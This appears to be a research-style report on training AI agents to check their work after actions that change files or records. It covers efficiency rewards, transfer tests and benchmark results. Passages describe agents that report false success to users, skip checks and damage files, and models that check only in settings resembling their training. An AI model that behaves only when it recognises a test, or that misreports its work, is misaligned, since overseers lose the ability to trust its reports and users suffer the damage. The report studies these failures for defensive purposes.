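When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write machine-learning programs, the model drifted strongly towards fast ones. On one text-classification task, the average running time fell drastically, and the model settled on a logistic regression that ran in less than a second and scored 0.64. A slower program scored 0.65, so the loss in score was small in this case. To correct the drift, the researchers multiplied each update by the duration of the action, which cancels $\Delta t_x$ in the formula. With this change, the agent stopped favouring fast programs.

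The formula may overstate the problem for other training systems, because it treats $\pi(x \mid s)$ as a share of the workers' time. If every worker starts a new rollout as soon as it finishes the last one, each action's share of the finished rollouts will eventually match how often the agent chooses it, however long the action takes. Slow rollouts would then be missing mainly at the start, or when the software discards those that arrive late. Yang and colleagues also note that slow actions often time out. If timeouts are the main reason slow rollouts are missing, a longer time limit would help more than weighting by duration, because a discarded rollout produces no update to weight.

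If the training software took rollouts as soon as they finished, the model would train mostly on short, easy tasks at first and on a cluster of hard ones later. To avoid this, MiniMax lets the software take finished rollouts only from a window at the front of the queue, which covers 30% of the batch in the company's example. The window moves forward only as the software uses the rollouts at the front, so quick tasks further back have to wait.

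### The case for efficiency rewards

Developers have good reasons to reward efficiency, since agents trained only on success often waste effort. Mo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CRISP*, trained search agents to answer difficult questions with fewer redundant steps. A strong model first worked backwards through completed searches and labelled each step as critical if it provided evidence for the answer that later steps didn't already provide. A smaller model learned to reproduce these labels and then scored the agent's rollouts during training. With $K$ critical and $T$ redundant steps, a rollout with a correct answer earns

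$$1 + 0.1\cdot\frac{K}{K + 0.7\,T},$$

and a rollout with a wrong answer earns 0. The researchers compared this with a reward for correct answers alone and with OTC-GRPO, an earlier method that charges for tool use without asking what each call contributes.

| Reward | BrowseComp, accuracy | BrowseComp, turns | HLE-Verified, accuracy | HLE-Verified, turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 36.2% | 30.95 | 33.0% | 9.86 |
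| Uniform charge for tool use | 29.4% | 21.15 | 31.9% | 4.55 |
| CRISP | 35.7% | 26.28 | 33.4% | 6.58 |

CRISP saved 15% of turns on one benchmark and 33% on the other, with almost no change in accuracy. The uniform penalty on calls saved more turns but lowered accuracy by nearly seven points on BrowseComp, where searches are long. This is the best evidence here that a uniform penalty can suppress observations an agent needs. The agent trained with CRISP made fewer searches on BrowseComp but opened more of the documents it found, so a selective reward can even increase the more informative observations.

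The agent trained with CRISP also continued to use fewer turns after Mo and colleagues removed the efficiency bonus and trained it further on HLE-Verified, rewarding only correct answers. It averaged 6.43 turns, compared with 10.18 for an agent that had never received the bonus, and the two were about equally accurate. Runs that ended without a valid answer were about 22% less common with CRISP on both benchmarks. On BrowseComp, this was largely because fewer runs reached the turn limit. By reducing wasted turns, an efficiency reward could in principle leave more turns for checks.

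It is doubtful that these results carry over to agents that change files. Searching and reading web pages doesn't change the environment, so a search agent that skips a check risks only a wrong answer. The HLE-Verified agents could also run code, but their reward still depended on their answer.

CRISP's labels would also be a problem because they judge each step in hindsight. If 5% of actions do damage and a check reveals 60% of that damage, 97% of checks find nothing. A clean directory listing adds no new evidence to the finished work, so a model trained on these labels would probably label it redundant. With four critical writes and one redundant read, the bonus falls by 0.015, equal to the check's value in the earlier example. With a read after each write, it falls by 0.041. The lasting effect would then be harmful, because an agent that had learned to skip clean checks might keep skipping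 them after the developer removed the bonus.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have trained the same agent with and without a speed or length reward and counted its checks or test runs. *CodeMidas* comes closest, because it tracks checking commands during training with test-based rewards, but it doesn't vary how strongly speed is rewarded. The claim that efficiency rewards discourage post-action checks is therefore an inference from how the rewards are calculated and from related results, such as the loss of accuracy under a uniform penalty for searching. The size of the effect is unknown. It could be small for test reruns, which often help the agent succeed, and large for checks of files that no grader examines.

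### Free read-only calls

The simplest remedy is to stop charging for calls that only read. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) does something similar when it scores shopping assistants. For each turn of the conversation, the score is

$$s_{\text{turn}} = \frac{\text{matched calls}}{\text{expected calls} + w_{\text{extra}}},$$

where $w_{\text{extra}}$ grows with the number of unjustified extra calls. Extra lookups are mostly forgiven, while an unjustified change to the shopping cart counts from the first one. This is a way to evaluate agents, but a developer could use the same distinction in a training reward. In the example with four writes, the penalty would then count four calls however often the agent read the results, provided that the tool-name term also ignored reads.

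Exempting read-only commands from the penalty can bring back the unnecessary commands it was meant to prevent, such as the repeated reads in Wang, Friedland and colleagues' experiment. Their rule against repeating a command in an unchanged environment would help, and so would a limit on the number of exempt reads. In a shell, a rule that exempts only commands that change nothing would penalize test runs, which are among the most useful checks but may leave temporary files behind. Even an exempt check takes up a turn and space in the transcript.

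### Speed rewards only for undamaged successes

CRISP and *FrogNano* reward efficiency only in successful rollouts, so an agent can't earn the bonus by failing quickly. A developer with snapshots of the environment could also withhold the bonus from successful rollouts that damaged the environment. An agent that deleted the notes and finished early would then get no bonus.

This still leaves a penalty on checks that find no damage. When two rollouts both succeed without causing damage, the one without a check is shorter and earns a larger speed bonus. Where damage is rare, even a small loss of bonus can outweigh the benefit of checking. The speed reward should therefore be small, and the developer should test whether the agent still checks on tasks where hazards are rare.

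When every rollout in a group succeeds without damage, their rewards differ only by speed. GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation then turns even a tiny penalty for a check into a strong signal against checking. Cursor leaves out that division for this reason. *FrogNano* discards groups whose task rewards are all equal before applying its length penalty, but this leaves the agent with no incentive to be quick on tasks it has mastered, where users probably want speed most.

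### Budgets that grow with the number of changes

In *Synthesize and Reward*, the call budget grows with the length of the reference solution. Raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 1 would allow eight calls for a solution with four writes, enough for a check after each. A more precise budget would add one call for each write in the reference solution, or two for a write that the agent should also check beforehand, such as a deletion.

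The budget must depend on the changes the task requires, because if it grew with the changes the agent made, the agent could get more calls by making unnecessary edits. The method therefore only works for tasks where the developer knows roughly what a good solution involves. The agent can also use the extra calls for anything, so a larger budget allows checks but doesn't encourage them.

### Several checks in one command

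An agent can also lower the price by combining calls. In a shell, it can save a list of the folder's contents, run the clean-up, and compare the list with the new contents, all in one command:

`ls -A > /tmp/before; git clean -f -d -q; ls -A | diff /tmp/before -`

This command uses one call and one turn, and it prints the name of every file or folder that has disappeared from the top level of the project. The agent therefore sees `notes.md` in the output instead of having to notice a missing entry. The developer's program may count the whole command as a single change, so to reward checking, it would have to detect the comparison inside the command.

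Combining checks into one command works less well when the output is long. Any penalty on tool output still applies, and a missing file is easy to overlook among hundreds of lines of test results. The agent also can't react until the whole command has finished. If it puts several changes before the check, the later ones run even when the first has gone wrong, as in the Gemini CLI incident.

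## Testing whether the check has become a habit

An agent can finish training with a high check rate and still lack the general habit defined at the start. To test for the habit, a developer can change one feature of the training environment at a time and see whether the agent still checks.

### The transfer test

The test needs two agents that start from the same model. One trains with injected hazards and a reward for catching damage. The other, the control, trains on the same tasks for equally long without the hazards or the extra reward. If both check equally often on new tasks, the special training made no difference to how often the agent checks. The developer then runs both agents under these conditions:

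| Condition | Example | Result that would count against a habit |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen hazard | `rsync --delete` removes files that exist only in the destination folder | The agent checks only after `git clean` |
| Unseen tools | Merging two records in a customer database | The agent checks only in a shell |
| No hazard | The usual clean-up in a folder with nothing to lose | The agent reports damage that didn't happen, or keeps looking for it |
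| No instruction | Neither the request nor the system prompt mentions checking | The agent stops checking |
| No reward for checking | Training continues on task success alone | The agent soon stops checking |

The last condition, removing the reward, requires more training. An agent with fixed weights receives no reward in any of the tests, so removing it has no effect unless the prompt mentions a score.

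A hazard the agent never met in training is most useful as a test when the response that worked in training would now do harm. Sakib (2026) set up such a case in *Luck Is Not Skill*, training Qwen3.5-2B in a simulated back office with tools for orders, refunds and shipments. A quarter of eligible tool calls met a fault, most often a temporary error, for which retrying was sensible. One fault that appeared only in the tests was a write that took effect but returned a timeout, so retrying without checking could repeat the change.

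Sakib also trained a control agent in an environment without faults, and fixed the random draws so that every agent faces the same fault schedule on a given test task. Otherwise one agent could look better by luck. The grader compares the final records with the expected ones, so the experiment measures success and doesn't count checks.

The test should include silent errors. Bench2Robust (Chen et al.) found that notes about recovery helped most with timeouts, rate limits, server errors and malformed responses, where they raised completion by 18 to 25 percentage points. A test limited to such obvious failures would probably overstate how well an agent handles silent errors.

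### What to count

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Check rate | Mutating actions after which the agent looks at the environment before changing anything else, out of all mutating actions |
| Detection rate | Damaging actions whose damage the agent recognises, out of all damaging actions |
| False alarm rate | Harmless actions after which the agent reports or tries to repair damage, out of all harmless actions |
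| Repair rate | Cases where the agent undoes the damage, out of those where it recognises it |
| Uninformative share | Checks whose output would be the same with and without the damage, out of all checks |

The developer should report the check rate separately for deletions, sent messages and ordinary edits. Snapshots are a better way to count damage than a language model that reads the transcript. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a benchmark of recorded runs in which even the judge that was best at spotting side effects, GPT-5.5 in Codex, identified the mistake in only 24.1% of 232 runs.

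The developer should also count the hazards that took effect. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) calls this number the fault dose. The dose ranged from zero, for instance when an agent made no tool calls, to several dozen. As in UndoBench, the developer should run each task without the hazard as well. In *OccuBench* (2026), nine models completed an average of 67.5% of tasks in a clean environment and 53.4% in one of the faulty ones, so the faults can't explain most of the failures in the faulty environment.

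### Two runs with the same ending

The detection rate alone can't distinguish an agent that always looks but recognises the damage it has done only half the time from one that looks half the time and always recognises it. Both detect half the damage they do, but the first needs to get better at reading results and the second needs to look more often.

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates such cases by recording when the agent received evidence of a fault. In one example, a user asks an airline's agent to change a flight. The tool returns a success message, but the reservation doesn't change. In one run, the agent tells the user that the flight has changed and reads the reservation only afterwards. In another, it reads the unchanged reservation first and still makes the same false claim. Only the second run is evidence that the agent disregarded what it saw.

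Let $T_E$ be the step at which the transcript first contains enough evidence to refute the false result, and $T_S$ the first step at which the agent uses the affected fact. The evidence is in time if $T_E < T_S$, late if it appears after $T_S$, and absent if it never appears. The researchers used a fault only if they could show that some ordinary sequence of tool calls would expose it in time. They ran five models on 120 such cases in simulated retail and airline environments, for 1,191 runs with a fault.

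One of their four faults, the update that never happens, is a direct test of post-action checks. The models differed enormously in when they saw the unchanged reservation:

| Model | Runs | In time | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 83% | 3% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 8% | 80% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 4% | 22% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

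Agents relied on the false success message in 101 of these 141 runs. In 17 of the 101, they had seen the unchanged reservation before relying on the message. In 27 they saw it only afterwards, and in 57 they never saw it. Therefore only 17 runs, not all 101, could support a claim that agents ignore contrary evidence.

Many of the checks also depended on a prompt. When the researchers removed a cue to read the reservation back, agents read it in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and never in time. They relied on the false message in all 115 runs, up from 76. An agent trained with such a cue could look careful throughout training and still fail the "no instruction" condition.

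He, Dong and colleagues also distinguish preventing an error, revising a false belief and repairing the environment. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent had stopped endorsing the false message by the end. This counts as revising a false belief, but the user may still have the old flight. In 14 of the 17 runs where the evidence came first, the agent still endorsed the message at the end.

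Automated analysis does not identify these events reliably. A language model that was told what would refute each fault was fairly accurate at classifying whether an agent had relied on it, but found the exact step where the reliance began in only 49% of cases. It also wrongly flagged 16 of 20 runs in which the agent encountered the fault without relying on it. A developer who wants to count detections this way should have people review a sample, as the researchers did with 120 runs.

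### When damage is rarer than in training

Damage needs to be frequent in training environments, but most actions in ordinary use cause none. In the earlier example, the check reveals 60% of damage ($d = 0.6$), with $g = 0.5$ and $c = 0.01$. Suppose the agent in that example raises a false alarm after 5% of harmless actions.

| | 40% of actions do damage | 1% of actions do damage |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain per check, after its cost | +0.11 | −0.007 |
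| Damage found in 100 checks | 24 | 0.6 |
| False alarms in 100 checks | 3 | 5 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 89% | 11% |

The agent behaves the same way in both columns. In training, eight of its nine alarms are real, so it's right to act on them. In ordinary use, only about one in nine is real, so an agent that still acts on every alarm will mostly be changing files that were fine. The false alarm rate on tasks without hazards therefore matters about as much as the detection rate.

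Checking after every action lowers the expected reward when only 1% of actions do damage. A user may still want the checks, because losing a production system's only credentials matters far more than one failed task. With the same $d$ and $c$, checking is justified at a 1% damage rate if finding damage is worth more than $0.01/(0.01 \cdot 0.6)$, or about 1.7 times the reward for completing a task.

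If training continues at the lower rate, the agent will probably stop checking. With one risky action per rollout, 92% of groups of eight rollouts contain no damage. In those groups a check can only lower the reward, so training discourages it. To prevent this, a developer could keep some hazardous tasks in every later stage of training, or put the hazard training last. None of the experiments discussed here compares these options.

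### Matching checks to the risk of the action

An average damage rate of 1% can hide large differences between actions. Suppose 5% of an agent's actions are bulk deletions and similar commands, which do damage 15% of the time, while the rest do damage about 0.26% of the time. The average is still 1%. With the figures above, a check gains 0.045 after a risky action and less than 0.001 after any other, before subtracting the 0.01 penalty for checking. The best policy therefore checks only after the risky actions, which account for three quarters of the damage.

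An agent can learn this policy only if the risk in training depends on what the action does. Bench2Robust and the experiment by Wu and colleagues injected failures at random across tool calls, which gives an agent no reason to be warier of a deletion than of a search. Training on real commands such as `git clean` avoids this problem if the tasks also include plenty of harmless edits.

Whether to check depends on the stakes as well as the probability. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that remembers a customer's address from sixty days ago. The agent can send routine printed documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before shipping something valuable. As in *Act-Then-Measure*, a check has value only if its result could change the agent's decision.

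One paper proves that, as the loss from a mistake grows, the best decision can move from acting at once to checking first, and then to declining without a check. Suppose the memory is wrong with probability 0.1, the check gives the right answer 90% of the time, declining the action has a loss of 1, and checking has a loss of 0.1. The agent should then act at once if the loss from a mistake is below about 3.1 and check first if it is between 3.1 and 72. Above 72 it should decline without checking, because even a reassuring result leaves a 1.2% chance that the memory is wrong.

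Their software gate, AMV-Guard, applies this reasoning before each action. On the ToolSandbox benchmark, it spent 34% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither let a harmful action through. It was still very cautious, allowing only 44% of actions, compared with 39% for the fixed policy. *TwinCheck* (2026) mentions two other safeguards that also focus on actions that change something or could do serious harm.

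All of these work before the action, when the agent can still decline. After a deletion, the agent can only carry on, attempt a repair or tell the user. A post-action check is therefore most useful just before a step that would make the loss permanent, such as overwriting the backup. A test could include pairs of tasks that use the same command and differ only in the value of the files. None of the reward schemes described earlier would obviously teach an agent to treat the two tasks in a pair differently, unless the penalty for damage depended on what the agent had lost.

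### Training in several domains

Developers usually train a model on more than agent tasks, and the other training can change how well it judges its own work. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B-Base in five domains: mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. The researchers trained a specialist model for each domain and one model on all five at once. They had each model judge its own finished answers, with or without seeing the full reasoning, and averaged the scores over four benchmarks, none of which involves tool use.

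| Model | Judging from the answer | Judging from the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Tool-use specialist | 77.1 | 91.1 |
| The other four specialists | 73.9–77.4 | 77.0–83.2 |
| Specialists merged by combining their weights | 80.6 | 82.3 |
| Trained on all five domains at once | 73.9 | 58.1 |

According to the paper, the specialist leads because an agent working over many turns has to evaluate each tool result before it continues, and so learns to monitor its own steps. If that is right, ordinary agent training already builds part of the skill that post-action checks need. But the study didn't test this explanation separately, and it used one small model and one set of tool-use tasks. Judging a finished piece of reasoning is quite different from deciding to list a folder. The models also weren't judging the same material, because each judged its own answers.

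The model trained on everything scored low largely because of instruction following, where it scored 27.5 when judging from the reasoning. Yet it had answered 93.5% of those prompts correctly. If the score is the share of correct verdicts, the model must have rejected most of its own correct answers. The paper attributes poor judging on such tasks to the opposite error, approving answers whose reasoning merely promised to follow the instructions.

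The same model matched the merged specialists on the tasks, so its benchmark scores did not show that its judgement had deteriorated. A developer should therefore run the transfer test straight after the hazard training and again after all the other training.

### Recognising the test environment

A model may also learn to check only in places that resemble its training environment. Training projects tend to be small and tidy, and some contain an untracked file that seems to have been placed where the agent could accidentally damage it. A policy that checks only when these signs are present earns the same training reward as one that checks everywhere, so the reward can't favour the general habit. This can happen without any intent to deceive.

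To test whether the agent's checking depends on the setting, a developer can put the same hazards in two sets of projects, one that looks like the training environments and one made of copies of real projects, used with their owners' permission. If the agent checked after 60% of deletions in the first set and 20% in the second, much of its checking would depend on the setting. The developer can also make untracked notes a less useful sign of a hazard by placing them in many training projects where nothing goes wrong.

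The model's written reasoning can help if it mentions a test, but a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Logs of real sessions avoid this problem because they record the agent in actual use. They can show how often the agent checks after a deletion, but without snapshots they can't show how much damage it missed.

### Which tests exist so far

None of the experiments described here runs the full transfer test on an agent trained to make post-action checks. Several cover a part of it:

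| Part of the test | Closest experiment with a trained agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen tasks | Li and Shi tested rules such as "read before you mutate" on new tasks from the same pool | Whether the behaviour carries over to other tools and rules |
| Unseen harness | Luo and colleagues tested their models on SWE-bench Verified | Whether the models checked more or better there, since the results give only task success |
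| Unseen hazards | Sakib kept two fault types for testing | Whether the agent looked before it retried |
| No hazard | Chen and colleagues found almost unchanged success on tasks without faults | False alarms and unnecessary checks |
| No instruction | Luo and colleagues removed the instruction to check from their training examples | Whether the models check after individual changes |
| Reward removed | Agents trained with CRISP kept their shorter searches after the efficiency bonus ended | Whether a check, which adds a step, would last as well |
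| Recognition of the test | None of those described here | Whether trained agents check as often in real projects |

A developer could fill several of these gaps with the suppressed updates in SSCBench. They are silent, can be used without cueing the agent to read back, and come with a record of whether the agent looked in time. Running them on an agent trained with file-system hazards, and on its control, would test whether the agent still checks when the hazards and tools are both new and no instruction tells it to.
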